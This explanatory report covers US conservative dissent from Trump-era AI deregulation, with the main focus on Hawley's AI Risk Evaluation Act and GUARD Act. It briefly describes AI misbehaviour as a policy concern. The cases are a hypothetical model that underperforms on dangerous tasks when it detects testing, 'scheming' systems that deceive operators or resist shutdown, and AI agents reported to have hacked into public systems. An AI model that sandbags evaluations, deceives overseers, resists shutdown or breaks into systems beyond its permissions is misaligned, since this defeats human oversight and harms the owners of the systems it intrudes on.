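# Right-wing populist opposition to AI deregulation in the United States

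## How AI safety rules became a Republican target in 2024, and who on the right disagreed

Some American conservatives are trying to put legal limits on artificial intelligence (AI) companies, against the policy of Donald Trump, a Republican president whom most of them support. Trump's White House and most Republican leaders hold that binding AI rules, especially state ones, would slow American companies and help China. The conservatives who disagree are mainly populists, who distrust large corporations as well as government and judge policy by its effect on workers, families and national sovereignty. The best known are Senator Josh Hawley of Missouri, Trump's former chief strategist Steve Bannon, the broadcaster Tucker Carlson and several Christian leaders.

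In 2023, politicians of both parties said they wanted AI safety rules. During the 2024 presidential campaign, support for such rules came to look like a Democratic position. Dissenters on the right are the main evidence of how far this partisan shift went.

### Agreement in 2023

On September 13, 2023, Senate Majority Leader Chuck Schumer, a Democrat, held a forum on AI with Democrat Martin Heinrich and Republicans Mike Rounds and Todd Young. The guests included Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and OpenAI's Sam Altman (Office of Senator Todd Young, *Young, Colleagues Host First "AI Insight Forum" with Tech Leaders*, 2023). More than 60 senators came. Schumer said that when he asked whether government had to play a role in regulating AI, everyone in the room raised a hand (Senate Democrats, *Majority Leader Schumer Delivers Remarks*).

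The show of hands did not commit anyone to a bill. Roll Call (2023) reported that opinions differed on methods, including on a proposal by Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal for a federal agency to license some AI systems. The shared agenda still included the most speculative dangers. In December the same four senators ran a forum on long-term risks and "doomsday scenarios". In *Senator Schumer Opening Statement*, Schumer (2023) planned to open the discussion of the risks with Young, a Republican.

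Between the two forums, on October 30, President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023). Its main safety provision used the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law, to have the Commerce Department require developers of certain large models to disclose their training plans, how they protected the finished model against theft, and the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to make a system misbehave. Until the department set its own criteria, the requirement covered any model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, or more than 10^23 if the training data were mainly biological sequences. Laws often use such thresholds to identify frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. The order listed three examples of serious danger: help with making chemical, biological,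 radiological or nuclear weapons, powerful cyberattacks, and models that evade human control through deception.

The same document also said that AI policy must be consistent with the administration's "dedication to advancing equity and civil rights", and it treated discrimination in hiring, housing and healthcare as a central harm. Because it covered both weapons tests and civil rights, Republicans who disliked the civil rights policy had a reason to repeal the whole document, including the weapons tests.

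### The 2024 campaign

At a rally in Iowa in December 2023, Trump promised to cancel Biden's AI order and "ban the use of AI to censor the speech of American citizens" (Lovelace, 2024). The Republican Party (2024) wrote the pledge to cancel the order into its platform on July 8, 2024. The two-sentence plank, placed between those on cryptocurrency and space, does not mention safety testing. In it, the party called the order "dangerous", said it hindered innovation and imposed "Radical Leftwing ideas", and offered in its place "AI Development rooted in Free Speech and Human Flourishing".

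Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, described the Republican platform's AI plank as a backlash against a White House that had tried to make AI law by decree, in the institute's *GOP platform distinguishes party from Democrats on tech matters*. That procedural objection may partly explain the plank, but the campaign itself mostly made other arguments.

One argument against safety rules was that they protect incumbents. Its main advocates were the tech right, the investors, founders and officials allied with Trump who want AI built fast with few rules. Three days before the platform appeared, the venture capitalists Andreessen and Horowitz (2024) wrote in *The Little Tech Agenda* that bad government policy was the greatest threat to startups. According to Axios' *Tech's billionaires warm to Trump* (2024), within two weeks both men had decided to donate to Trump's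 campaign, after Musk endorsed him, and were saying that Biden's moves on AI and crypto favored established firms. On their podcast, Horowitz read the repeal pledge aloud and approved of it. He added that the two had discussed the proposals with Trump over dinner, as Fortune (2024) reported. Andreessen worried that the United States would hold itself back while China pressed ahead. Trump's running mate, JD Vance, a former venture capitalist, had told a Senate hearing that month that premature regulation would entrench the existing tech giants.

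Trump had made the pledge seven months before the investors endorsed him. They added money and an economic argument that a party hostile to Big Tech could accept. The argument fits Biden's order poorly. Fortune's *Andreessen Horowitz founders endorse Trump* (2024), which reported their alarm, noted that only Big Tech firms had computers fast enough to trigger the order's reporting duty. A duty that applied only to the largest developers was unlikely to shield them from smaller competitors, though a later government could have lowered the threshold.

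Senator Ted Cruz of Texas, then the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, combined the argument that AI rules protect incumbents with a charge of censorship. In his July 2024 statement, Senate Commerce Committee's *Congress Should Not Allow a Big Govt-Big Tech Takeover of AI*, he argued that rich AI entrepreneurs exaggerate the danger of their products, place former employees in government to write the rules, and then applaud the new bureaucracy, which shuts out their competitors. Economists call this regulatory capture. In September Cruz wrote to the RAND Corporation, a research institute, to demand details of its part in drafting Biden's order. The Benton Institute's *Sen Cruz Sounds Alarm Over Industry Role* (2024) reproduces the headline, which refers to a "Censorship Agenda". He later asserted, in Senate Commerce Committee's *Sen. Cruz Investigates AI Nonprofit for Potential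 Misuse of Taxpayer Funds*, that the real aim of the "safety" agenda was a framework for policing speech that the left found objectionable. This charge had some basis in the order's passages on bias, but not in those on bioweapons and cyberattacks.

Not all Republican senators had moved with him. In the summer of 2024 the Commerce Committee approved a bill to give a statutory basis to the federal AI Safety Institute, which tested advanced models and wrote voluntary guidelines. MeriTalk lists three Republicans among the sponsors: Young, Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee and Roger Wicker of Mississippi. The committee rejected several amendments by Cruz to weaken Biden's order, but adopted one against guidance that any race or sex is superior. Because Democrats controlled the committee, his defeats are weak evidence of Republican opinion, and the sponsorships are better evidence. Cruz also opposed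 a bipartisan AI bill by John Thune, who later became the Republican majority leader, according to GovTech.

Fortune observed that AI was not yet a top concern for voters. Trump mentioned it only once in his 92-minute convention speech, when he said how much electricity it would need.

### From pledge to policy

Trump revoked Biden's AI order on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office. The White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025) revoked 78 of Biden's actions, on subjects from racial equity to climate policy, and listed the AI order 59th. Its opening section criticizes diversity programs, open borders and "climate extremism" but doesn't mention AI. Three days later Trump signed a replacement order that told officials to review everything agencies had done under Biden's order, revise or rescind whatever conflicted with American leadership in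 AI, and write an "AI Action Plan". The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Takes Action to Enhance America's AI Leadership* (2025) described the old requirements as "onerous and unnecessary government control".

On February 11, 2025, Vance spoke at an international AI summit in Paris whose predecessor in Britain had focused on safety. He said he had come to talk about "AI opportunity" and that nobody would win the future by "hand-wringing about safety", according to the transcript Roll Call published as *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris* (2025). He repeated the campaign's arguments that heavy regulation could kill a young industry and that, when a massive incumbent asks for safety rules, officials should ask who benefits from them.

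In the speech, Vance also made promises to the coalition's populist wing, which could later hold the administration to them. He said that AI would never replace human beings and that workers would have a seat at the table. He favored stopping predators from reaching children online, but not stopping adults from reading opinions. Near the end, he acknowledged that concerns about safety do not all "go out the window".

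By December 2025, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* was calling Trump's views on AI "de facto GOP orthodoxy" and naming Bannon and Hawley as the exceptions.

### Why the populist right was open to dissent

The populist right had spent years fighting technology companies before AI became an issue, so it was unlikely to accept that less regulation simply means more freedom. After Twitter and Facebook suspended Trump's accounts in January 2021, many conservatives concluded that a private company could threaten free speech as seriously as a government could. Parents' complaints about social media led to Blackburn's Kids Online Safety Act, which passed the Senate in July 2024. Hawley investigated Google when he was Missouri's attorney general and later criticized the market power of the largest platforms in his book *The Tyranny of Big Tech*.

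The same grievance led Cruz and Bannon to opposite conclusions. Cruz feared censorship by officials and companies acting together, so he wanted to keep officials away from AI, while Bannon feared the companies themselves. In New Lines Magazine's *Steve Bannon and Elon Musk Are Battling for the Soul of Trumpism*, Bannon complains that the country has been handed to a few technology billionaires and promises to fight them at every step.

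Mitchell (2026), in *Inside 'the Most Brutal Fight in Washington'*, an article for the conservative Daily Signal, maps the resulting camps. The dissenting groups overlap, and Hawley belongs to several:

- Populist officeholders, among them Hawley and Governor Ron DeSantis of Florida, objected when Trump moved against state AI laws in December 2025.
- Bannon and his circle, including the writer Joe Allen, fear mass job losses and oppose the pursuit of superintelligence, meaning AI that would exceed human ability in nearly all intellectual work.
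- Carlson and some other conservative media figures have brought doubts about AI to audiences that otherwise hear mostly pro-Trump views.
- Pro-family groups such as the Institute for Family Studies want the well-being of children and families to count for more than the growth of the industry.
- Christian leaders object that AI companies are taking over questions about human dignity and the soul.
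- National security conservatives oppose selling advanced chips to China, though many share the White House's wish to win the AI race.

Thirty-three conservative intellectuals also called for regulation in a manifesto, which the Lexington Institute rebuked in *AI Values Take Center Stage in Senate Hearing, Sen. Cruz Announcement*.

Tim Estes, who founded a company that makes AI products for children, told Mitchell that the populist, pro-family and national security camps make up more than 80% of Trump's base. He cited no survey, and stricter rules on AI for children might well help his business.

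### Present harms and loss of control

Much of this dissent concerns present harms: lost jobs, surveillance, chatbots that endanger children, and power bills that rise when data centers move in. Loss of control, in which an AI system acts against its operators' intentions and they cannot stop or correct it, is a separate concern. Biden's order addressed both, but a politician can worry about one without the other.

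Senator Ted Cruz dismissed existential dangers from AI as "all theoretical" in the same statement in which he promoted his own bills against sexual deepfakes and children's use of social media. Democrats are also split between concern about present harms and concern about existential ones. At the 2023 safety summit in Britain, Vice President Kamala Harris asked whether a faulty algorithm that throws an old man off his health plan is not "existential for him". So a Republican vote to restrict children's chatbots is good evidence of concern about present harms but weak evidence of support for the frontier AI rules that the party turned against in 2024.

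### Shallow, reversible, and how to tell

Whether the partisan divide is shallow and whether it is reversible are separate questions. The divide is shallow if it exists in leaders' statements and party platforms but has not changed what the party's members and voters believe. It is reversible if it closes again in positions, votes and laws when events or incentives change. Republican voters might want AI rules for years while donors and party leaders prevent them from becoming law, which would make the divide shallow but durable. Or voters might sincerely adopt the deregulatory position and then drop it after a disaster.

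Five things that anyone can observe bear on the two claims:

1. What Republican officials say. Statements cost little, and many have an exit built in, as Vance's did in Paris.
2. How they vote. Recorded votes are best, because a voice vote like the one on the AI Safety Institute bill leaves no list of who agreed.
3. What becomes law. Any senator can introduce a bill, but passing one takes the consent of leaders who control the schedule and usually a president's signature. The content matters too, since a law on deepfakes settles nothing about frontier AI.
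4. What voters think. Polls test shallowness most directly, though people may favor a rule without caring enough to vote on it.
5. Whether dissent survives a direct signal from Trump. Political scientists use the term elite cue for a signal from a party leader that tells supporters which side of an issue is theirs. Opinions that nobody has yet challenged in this way may be weaker than they look.

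Some conservative dissenters favored AI rules before 2024 and never stopped. Hawley, who made a licensing proposal in 2023, is the clearest example. Their persistence shows that the Republican turn against AI rules was incomplete, but only people who accepted deregulation and later rejected it are evidence of a reversal. A changed vote by a senator who had sided with Cruz would therefore be stronger evidence of reversal than more speeches by Hawley. Many conservatives fit neither group, because they had no public position on AI before 2024 and formed their first one after Trump had taken a side.

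## Hawley's bill to require federal testing of advanced AI

Hawley set out his position on frontier AI most fully in a bill that he and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, introduced on September 29, 2025, eight months after Trump revoked Biden's order. The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), or S. 2938, would require developers of the largest AI models to take part in a federal testing program before release. The tests would cover loss of control, weapons and threats to jobs. Trump repealed this kind of rule, so support for the bill is directly relevant to the 2024 divide.

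The sponsors presented the bill as an alternative to "a hands-off approach to AI", according to Axios' *Hawley and Blumenthal unveil AI evaluation bill* (2025), published the day the bill was introduced.

### What the bill covers and forbids

The bill covers AI systems trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, the main threshold in Biden's order. The energy secretary could propose a different definition, but it would take effect only after Congress enacted a resolution approving it. The threshold would probably lag behind the technology, since a system that reached the same ability with less computing would not be covered until Congress acted.

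The bill's requirements apply to anyone who designs, produces, owns or substantially modifies such a system for commercial use, starting when a company takes steps to begin the training run. The company must join an Advanced Artificial Intelligence Evaluation Program at the Department of Energy and, on request, provide whatever the program needs. That may include the source code, the training data, details of the model's design, and the model weights, which are the numbers learned in training that let anyone with enough computers run a copy of the model.

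The program would measure how likely a system is to cause an "adverse AI incident". The bill's definition includes:

- loss of control
- a risk that a foreign adversary or terrorist group turns the system into a weapon
- a threat to critical infrastructure
- "scheming behavior", in which a system deceives its designers or operators, for example by hiding what it can do
- a significant erosion of civil liberties, economic competition and healthy labor markets

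The economic item fits oddly with the others. Testers can check in a laboratory whether a model deceives them, but its effect on wages depends on how thousands of employers use it. Still, Hawley judges technology by its effect on workers, so the economic item may be one of his main reasons for wanting the program.

The bill also defines loss of control very broadly. A system that resists being shut down qualifies, and so does one that "deviates from rules established by human designers or operators", which nearly every chatbot occasionally does. The broad definition has little effect while a bad test result carries no penalty, but it would matter a great deal if a later law attached penalties to it.

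No one may deploy a covered system without joining the program and supplying what the department requested. Deploying means releasing the system, selling it, publishing it as open source, or otherwise giving outsiders access to it. The fine is at least $1 million for each day of violation, with no upper limit. A company that withholds materials the department requested owes the fine even if it never releases the model.

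### One developer's path through the program

Suppose that a company called Ridgeline plans a model that will take 3 × 10^26 operations to train, three times the threshold.

1. Ridgeline prepares the training run and so becomes a covered developer, months before it has anything to sell. It joins the program.
2. The Energy Department requests the code, the weights and a description of the training data. Ridgeline sends them. The bill sets no deadline for the request or for the tests that follow.
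3. Government red teams try to break the model's safeguards, using methods at least as good as those they expect from real attackers. Where feasible, independent assessors run classified tests of their own.
4. The testers discover that the model performs worse on dangerous tasks when it detects that someone is testing it. The department describes this in a formal report to Ridgeline and recommends ways to contain the risk.
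5. Ridgeline releases the model anyway. It has met both of its duties, and the bill contains no score that a model must reach and no clause that lets the secretary refuse a release.
6. The department uses the results in its advice to Congress.

Had Ridgeline kept back the weights and released the model regardless, it would have owed at least $90 million after 90 days.

### Superintelligence and permanent oversight

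The program would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it. Its main product would be a plan for permanent federal oversight, due within 360 days of enactment and updated every year. In the plan, the secretary would have to recommend standards, certification procedures and licensing requirements based on the test results, and propose ways to monitor AI hardware and cloud computing automatically. The secretary would also suggest whether the work needs more money or a new agency.

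The bill defines artificial superintelligence as a system that has three features, or could easily be modified to have all three. The system works autonomously for long stretches toward broad objectives, matches or exceeds human performance in most domains, and could change its own functions in ways that might plausibly get around human control. This is a lower threshold than the term usually implies, since a system that only matched human performance could qualify.

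The program would have to help Congress judge whether AI systems could reach superintelligence or threaten humanity's existence. It would also have to develop options for preventing or managing superintelligence if it seemed likely to arise, "including potential nationalization or other strategic measures". Congress would have to pass another law to ban superintelligence or authorize the takeover of a company. Hawley, a Republican, was asking the government to study nationalizing AI companies while his party's leaders were trying to deregulate them.

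### From licensing to testing

Two years earlier, in September 2023, Hawley and Blumenthal had proposed something stricter in a one-page outline for a law, the *Bipartisan Framework for U.S. AI Act*. Hawley was then the senior Republican on a Senate subcommittee on technology and the law, and Blumenthal was its chairman. The first item in the framework was a licensing regime for AI companies, and Blumenthal also mentioned licensing first when he described the framework in News 12 Connecticut's *Sens. Blumenthal, Hawley work on bill to protect public* (2023).

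| | 2023 framework | 2025 bill |
|---|---|---|
| Systems covered | Advanced general-purpose models such as GPT-4, and models for high-risk uses such as facial recognition | Models trained with more than 10^26 operations |
| Who oversees them | A new independent body | The Energy Department |
| What a developer needs | A license, conditional on risk management, testing before release, data governance and incident reporting | Participation in the program and delivery of requested materials |
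| Enforcement | Audits, action by the oversight body, private lawsuits, possibly state attorneys general | A fine of at least $1 million a day |
| Superintelligence | Not mentioned | Assessments for Congress and options up to nationalization |
| Other subjects | Export controls, labels on deepfakes, limits on AI for children | None |

The bill is narrower than the 2023 framework and easier for a developer to satisfy. The framework would have made a license depend on how well a company managed its risks, while the bill makes release depend on cooperation with the testers. On licensing, the bill only requires the energy secretary to make recommendations. It goes further than the framework on the most speculative dangers, which the framework did not name. Hawley took up company liability and children's chatbots, which the framework also covered, in separate bills.

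Hawley had worked with the same Democrat toward much the same end before Trump promised to cancel Biden's order. His bill therefore shows that a Republican senator could keep favoring binding rules for frontier AI through the campaign and the first months of Trump's presidency. Evidence that Republicans reversed their position has to come from those who joined him. Hawley's own proposals moved from licensing to mandatory testing between 2023 and 2025, which brought him closer to his party's position but still left him far from it.

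### Is it a licensing regime?

Many readers interpreted the bill as a system of federal approval. Nextgov's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* (2025) reported that a company could not release a model until it met "the bill's required safety criteria". *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI*, in the libertarian magazine *Reason*, described "testing and approval before deployment". It also quoted Dean Ball of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that favors technological progress, who called the bill "a federally mandated veto point on the future of AI".

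Ball's colleagues developed the objection in April 2026, after another Republican senator had copied the testing program into a larger draft. In the Foundation for American Innovation's *The TRUMP AMERICA AI Act Is a Disaster* (2026), they argued that Washington had already settled this debate in favor of voluntary testing and against an "FDA for AI models", an agency that would have to approve models as the Food and Drug Administration approves drugs.

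The sponsors answer that the bill is meant to inform Congress and the public about the risks of AI. *Hawley, Blumenthal Introduce Bipartisan AI Evaluation Legislation to Put Americans First* (2025), from Senator Hawley's office, quotes him promising "common-sense testing and oversight" to that end. A year later he had a further argument, because the Trump administration had begun to review new models itself under Executive Order 14409. The order set up what *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (2026), from Senator Warner's office, calls a "voluntary pre-release review framework". Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reports that Hawley said he was glad the administration was doing some testing informally and wanted to "put a little more process around it". On this account, his bill would only make permanent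 and compulsory the reviews that Trump's officials already carried out by agreement.

The bill's text supports the sponsors on the main point, since a model that failed every test could still go on sale. But the critics have found a real weakness, because the bill does not define "participate", sets no deadline for the department, and provides no way to appeal. An official who disliked a model could keep requesting material, and the company could not release anything without risking a fine while a request was open. Chemical Facility Security News' *Review* (2025), a blog post, acknowledged that the bill gives the department no regulatory oversight of developers, but still called it "a de facto regulatory scheme" because of the fine and predicted that it would turn into active regulation. A deadline for the department would remove much of the objection about delay. It would not remove the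 suspicion that licensing would come next, which is reasonable because the sponsors proposed licensing in 2023 and their bill orders a recommendation about it.

### Delay and China

Reason's article opposed the bill on economic grounds. It argued that companies would spend time and money on compliance that they could have spent on "maintaining American AI dominance", and that the United States would fall behind in the AI race. The magazine did not estimate how long the delay would be, and the length can't be worked out from the bill's text because it depends on how fast the department works. Read literally, though, the bill would delay any model due for release in the first weeks. The department would have 90 days to set up the program, but the ban on deployment has no later starting date, so a company would have to take part in a program that did not yet exist.

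Most of Hawley's Republican colleagues raise China when they discuss any AI rules. At a hearing Hawley chaired on September 30, 2026, Rick Scott of Florida said the US had to stay competitive because the Chinese Communist Party "wants to destroy our way of life", and Joni Ernst of Iowa said the US must not fall behind, as Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026) reported. Ernst also acknowledged fears about the technology.

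Blumenthal answers the charge of delay by arguing that the companies are already moving too fast. In the 2025 press release, he accused them of having "rushed to market with products that are unsafe". On China, both senators treat testing as part of national defense, since the harms it screens for include an adversary's use of an American model as a weapon.

A version of the China objection that is harder to answer is that the ban could be hard to enforce against Chinese developers. It applies to any "person" who deploys a large model in American commerce, so on paper it covers a Chinese laboratory that publishes its weights online. But as the Foundation for American Innovation pointed out in its discussion of liability, suing a foreign company with no American presence requires an international procedure that is especially slow with China. American developers would comply or pay the fine,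 while a Chinese competitor might do neither and its model would still be available to American users.

### Is the Energy Department the right tester?

The foundation also objected to the choice of agency. The Commerce Department already has a Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the renamed AI Safety Institute, which tests models by agreement with their developers. The bill would create a second testing program in a different department, within 90 days and without new funding.

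The foundation was more worried about theft. A file of model weights can represent billions of dollars of research and fit on a thumb drive, and each additional copy gives spies another target. The foundation counted 159 successful intrusions into the Energy Department's computers between 2010 and 2014. It also said that Russian intelligence got into the department's business networks in 2020, and that in July 2025 foreign hackers breached a Kansas City plant that makes about 80% of the non-nuclear parts of American nuclear weapons.

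The bill only partly addresses this concern. It calls for classified testing and lets the department decide what to request, so officials could leave the weights on the company's own machines and test them there. But it sets no rules for how the department must store any weights it collects. This omission is surprising because the bill lists foreign adversaries among its main concerns, and its sponsors could fix it without giving up mandatory tests. They could also fix the shortage of money, though the bill leaves it to the secretary to suggest more funding after the program has started.

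Some critics on the right object to giving Washington this power at all. *Trump, Blackburn Push to Federalize AI Control*, an article in The New American, the magazine of the anti-communist John Birch Society, warned of "compelled access" to companies' code and of an agency that could test AI, write the rules for it and decide who may operate. Under Hawley's bill, populists would have to rely on a government they distrust to restrain companies they also distrust. Hawley has made clear that the companies worry him more. Under the current arrangement, he said in Roll Call's *AI rush prompts raft of guardrail proposals*, "the corporations do whatever they want".

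Supporters outside Congress think the companies' own predictions justify the tests. Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, argued that if Silicon Valley is right that its products could surpass human intelligence, Congress needs to get serious about oversight. MacKenzie published his statement for the group in *Sen. Hawley Introduces AI Oversight Legislation*.

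### One Republican cosponsor

For almost six months, no other Republican signed on to Hawley's bill. In November 2025, the American Institute of Physics' tracking page, *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, listed one Democratic cosponsor and no Republicans. Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee became the first Republican cosponsor in March 2026, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *New Cosponsor Added for S 2938* (2026). In June, LegisLetter's *S. 2938* still listed only Blumenthal and one Republican from Tennessee. Hawley and Blackburn were thus the bill's only Republican sponsors in a Senate where the party held more than 50 seats. Blackburn was also the only cosponsor among the 28 members of the Commerce Committee, which has to approve the bill first.

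In 2024, before Trump returned to office, Blackburn cosponsored the bill to give the AI Safety Institute a basis in law, so she already favored some federal testing. She later moved from supporting voluntary tests to supporting compulsory ones, while the president moved in the opposite direction. Her shift is only slight evidence of a reversal, since she is one senator and had already supported some testing.

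Senator Blackburn also tried to attach Trump's name to Hawley's testing program by including it in her TRUMP AMERICA AI Act. The program was already in the outline her office issued in December 2025. Her office's *TRUMP AMERICA AI Act Section-by-Section* shows that the full draft, which followed in March, also contained the program, including the ban on deployment before compliance. Blackburn said that Trump had asked her to introduce a national framework. When Mitchell (2026), in *Blackburn Releases Framework for AI Rulebook*, asked whether the White House supported her draft, a spokesperson mentioned only "productive conversations with legislators". Two days after Blackburn released the draft, the White House published its own framework, which called for a "minimally burdensome national standard". Trump may well have wanted a bill from her, but there is no sign that he wanted it to include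 the testing program.

### The request for a vote

In September 2026 Hawley and Blumenthal wrote to the leaders of Congress to ask for a vote. Solender (2026) published parts of the letter in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*. The senators wrote that swarms of AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks on their own) had hacked into public websites and systems and "removed lingering doubts" about the damage they could do. "Industry-led evaluations are not enough", they added. Two months before the letter, agents that OpenAI was testing had broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. About a week before it, current and former employees of Anthropic and OpenAI had warned publicly that the companies' products could endanger humanity.

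The hacking strengthens the case for outside testers, but it also shows a gap in the bill. A company that runs a model on its own computers has not deployed it under the bill's definition, so the ban would not have stopped a test like OpenAI's. The duty to participate starts earlier and might have let government testers see the behavior first, but only if they had chosen to examine the model at that stage. At the September 30 hearing, Marius Hobbhahn, founder of the testing organization Apollo Research, recommended mandatory evaluations during development and internal use. Blumenthal urged support for S. 2938 at the same hearing, while Hawley was also promoting a new plan to make companies liable for rogue agents.

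Congressional leaders did not schedule a vote. Trump opposed new restrictions, and House Speaker Mike Johnson signaled that the House would not act on AI before a recess that lasted past the election. John Barrasso, the second-ranking Republican in the Senate, told Roll Call that he saw no AI proposal close to a vote. S. 2938 also faced an obstacle in committee, because the chair, Ted Cruz, was working on a rival bill with Majority Leader John Thune and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar. People interviewed for *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) considered the rival bill the only one with a chance before 2027.

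Newsweek's *Who are Josh Hawley's allies in national data center moratorium?* (2026) reported on November 13 that, after Republicans lost the midterm elections, Hawley urged his colleagues to pass legislation before they gave up their Senate majority. By then his most prominent demand was a pause in building data centers. There is no record of a committee or floor vote on S. 2938 by early December 2026, and the bill will expire when the new Congress meets in January 2027 unless both chambers pass it first.

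The sponsors could reintroduce the bill in a Senate that may be more favorable to it. Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, called in September for strong federal standards with independent testing. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, so even with Democratic support, a vote would show how many Republicans besides Hawley and Blackburn are willing to make testing compulsory.

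## Hawley's bills on children's chatbots and company liability

Hawley found many more Republican allies for restricting children's use of chatbots than for testing advanced AI. He is the lead sponsor of the U.S. Senate's *GUARD Act* (2026), which would keep minors away from chatbots that act as friends or romantic partners. By May 2026, the bill had 20 sponsors, including seven Republicans, and the Judiciary Committee had approved it unanimously. Only one other Republican had joined him on S. 2938, his bill to require federal testing of advanced AI. Hawley also sponsored a bill that would let people sue AI companies over harm from their products, and in September 2026 he proposed making companies liable for AI agents that break into computers.

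### What the GUARD Act would require

The Guidelines for User Age-verification and Responsible Dialogue (GUARD) Act's central rule would ban "AI companions" for anyone under 18, even with a parent's permission. The committee rewrote the bill before approving it, and the amended text defines a companion as a chatbot that simulates a sustained relationship or emotional interaction with its user. To meet the definition, the chatbot must also show attachment to the user, engage with the user's emotional disclosures, or keep up a persona and present itself as a sentient being, a fictional character or a social entity.

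To enforce the ban, companies would have to require an account from anyone who wanted to use a companion and establish with reasonable certainty that the account holder was an adult. Typing in a birth date would not be enough. Companies could accept a government identity document, or rely on age information that a bank, an app store or the maker of a phone's operating system had already taken from one. When the law took effect, 180 days after enactment, companies would have to freeze every existing companion account until its owner passed the check. They would also have to repeat the checks periodically.

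The disclosure rules apply more broadly, to nearly every chatbot that a company offers to the public. The chatbot would have to tell the user at the start of each conversation that it is an AI system and not a human. It could not claim to be a therapist, doctor, lawyer or other licensed professional, and would have to remind users regularly to consult one for professional advice.

The bill would also create two federal crimes. The first is offering a chatbot while knowing, or recklessly disregarding, that it engages minors in sexually explicit conduct or supplies them with sexually explicit material. The second covers chatbots that solicit, induce or coerce minors into suicide, self-harm or imminent violence. Each offense would carry a fine of up to $250,000 but no prison term. The U.S. attorney general could also sue for civil penalties of up to $250,000 for each violation of the rules on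 age and disclosure. One such penalty would be small for a large AI company, but if a court counted 1,000 minors' accounts as separate violations, the maximum would be $250 million.

The version Hawley introduced was broader and had lower fines. It required age checks for almost all chatbots and made it a crime to design one that "poses a risk" of soliciting sexual conduct from minors. The committee limited the age checks to companion chatbots, rewrote the crimes to cover what a chatbot actually does, and raised the maximum fines above $100,000.

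### The bill's progress in Congress

Hawley introduced the bill on October 28, 2025, with Republican Katie Britt of Alabama and three Democrats. Parents whose children had harmed or killed themselves after talking to chatbots attended the announcement. *Hawley Introduces Bipartisan Bill Protecting Children from AI Chatbots with Parents, Colleagues* (2025), published by the senator's office, quotes him accusing chatbots of using "fake empathy" to form relationships with children.

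In December seven more senators joined as cosponsors, including three Republicans: Tom Cotton of Arkansas, Mike Lee of Utah and James Lankford of Oklahoma. The three Republicans gave their reasons in *Hawley Bill to Protect Children from AI Chatbots Gains New Cosponsors* (2025), from Hawley's office. Cotton wanted age checks to keep AI-generated explicit material from minors. Lankford said parents should not have to wonder whether a digital tool in their home was manipulating their children. Lee compared chatbots to online predators and wanted to punish technology companies for "lying to our children". None of the three mentioned weapons, loss of control or any other danger from more capable models. Pete Ricketts of Nebraska and Marsha Blackburn later brought the number of Republican sponsors to seven.

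The Senate Judiciary Committee approved the GUARD Act on April 30, 2026, with bereaved parents in the room (Senator Hawley's office, *Senator Hawley's GUARD Act to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots Passes Committee*, 2026). Hawley called the bill "very modest" and said he had at times thought the sponsors should have gone further (Duball, *US Senate Judiciary tees up AI chatbot, companion safety debate*). Senator Katie Britt urged the leaders of both parties to help move it quickly through the full Senate (Senator Britt's office, *U.S. Senator Katie Britt Priorities Advanced out of Senate Judiciary Committee*, 2026).

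In September 2026 the full Senate had still not voted on the bill, according to *AI Tech Can Leave Children Vulnerable*, an appeal in support of it. Hawley demanded that Majority Leader John Thune hold an immediate vote and threatened to force one, according to Fox News' *Hawley champions GUARD Act*. Like S. 2938, the bill will expire in January 2027 unless both chambers pass it first.

Hawley's chatbot bill also competes with the CHATBOT Act, which Republican Ted Cruz and Democrat Brian Schatz introduced two days before the Judiciary Committee's vote. The CHATBOT Act restricts chatbots for children under 13 and does not require age verification. Companies would have to offer family accounts that let parents read a child's chats and set time limits. OpenAI supports the act, Mitchell (2026) reported in *Hawley's AI Chatbot Bill Expected to Pass Committee*. Cruz's Commerce Committee approved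 it unanimously in August, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cruz, Schatz's CHATBOT Act Advances to the Senate Floor*. Republican senators who want to protect children from chatbots can therefore choose a bill that the industry accepts.

In the House, Republican Blake Moore of Utah and Democrat Valerie Foushee of North Carolina introduced a companion bill to the GUARD Act on the day the Judiciary Committee voted. BillTrack50, a legislative tracking service, lists five Republican and three Democratic sponsors and shows no action after the bill's referral to committees.

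The House passed a wider package on children's online safety, the KIDS Act, by 267 votes to 117 on June 29, 2026. PYMNTS's *House Passes Bipartisan Children's Online Safety Package, but Senate Divide Clouds Prospects* (2026) lists a provision requiring chatbots to disclose that they are AI, which is the mildest part of Hawley's bill. The package did not include the override of state AI laws that many Senate Republicans wanted. It also left out the "duty of care" in the Senate's Kids Online Safety Act, which would require platforms to design their products with children's safety in mind, so the two chambers still had to settle their differences.

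### Objections to age verification

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, has campaigned against the GUARD Act since its first version. It argued that the bill would make countless companies collect sensitive identity data, discourage people from speaking freely and cut teenagers off from useful tools. EFF's *Tell Congress* added that the bill would shut out adults who can't prove their age, and push out smaller developers while strengthening the largest technology companies. The last point resembles the tech right's 2024 argument against Biden's AI order.

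The committee's amendments narrowed the bill. EFF acknowledged that this addressed some of its broadest concerns, but said that serious problems remained for privacy, speech and parental choice.

To answer privacy objections, the sponsors can cite the bill's limits on age-check data. Companies may collect only what they need to verify that a user is an adult, must encrypt the data in transit and delete it when they no longer need it, and may not sell or share it. A company that relied on an app store's age information might never see an identity document. But every adult user would still need an age-verified account, and the bill's data rules do not cover users' conversations. Many people tell a companion chatbot things they would tell no one else, and a breach that connected their names with those conversations could do great harm.

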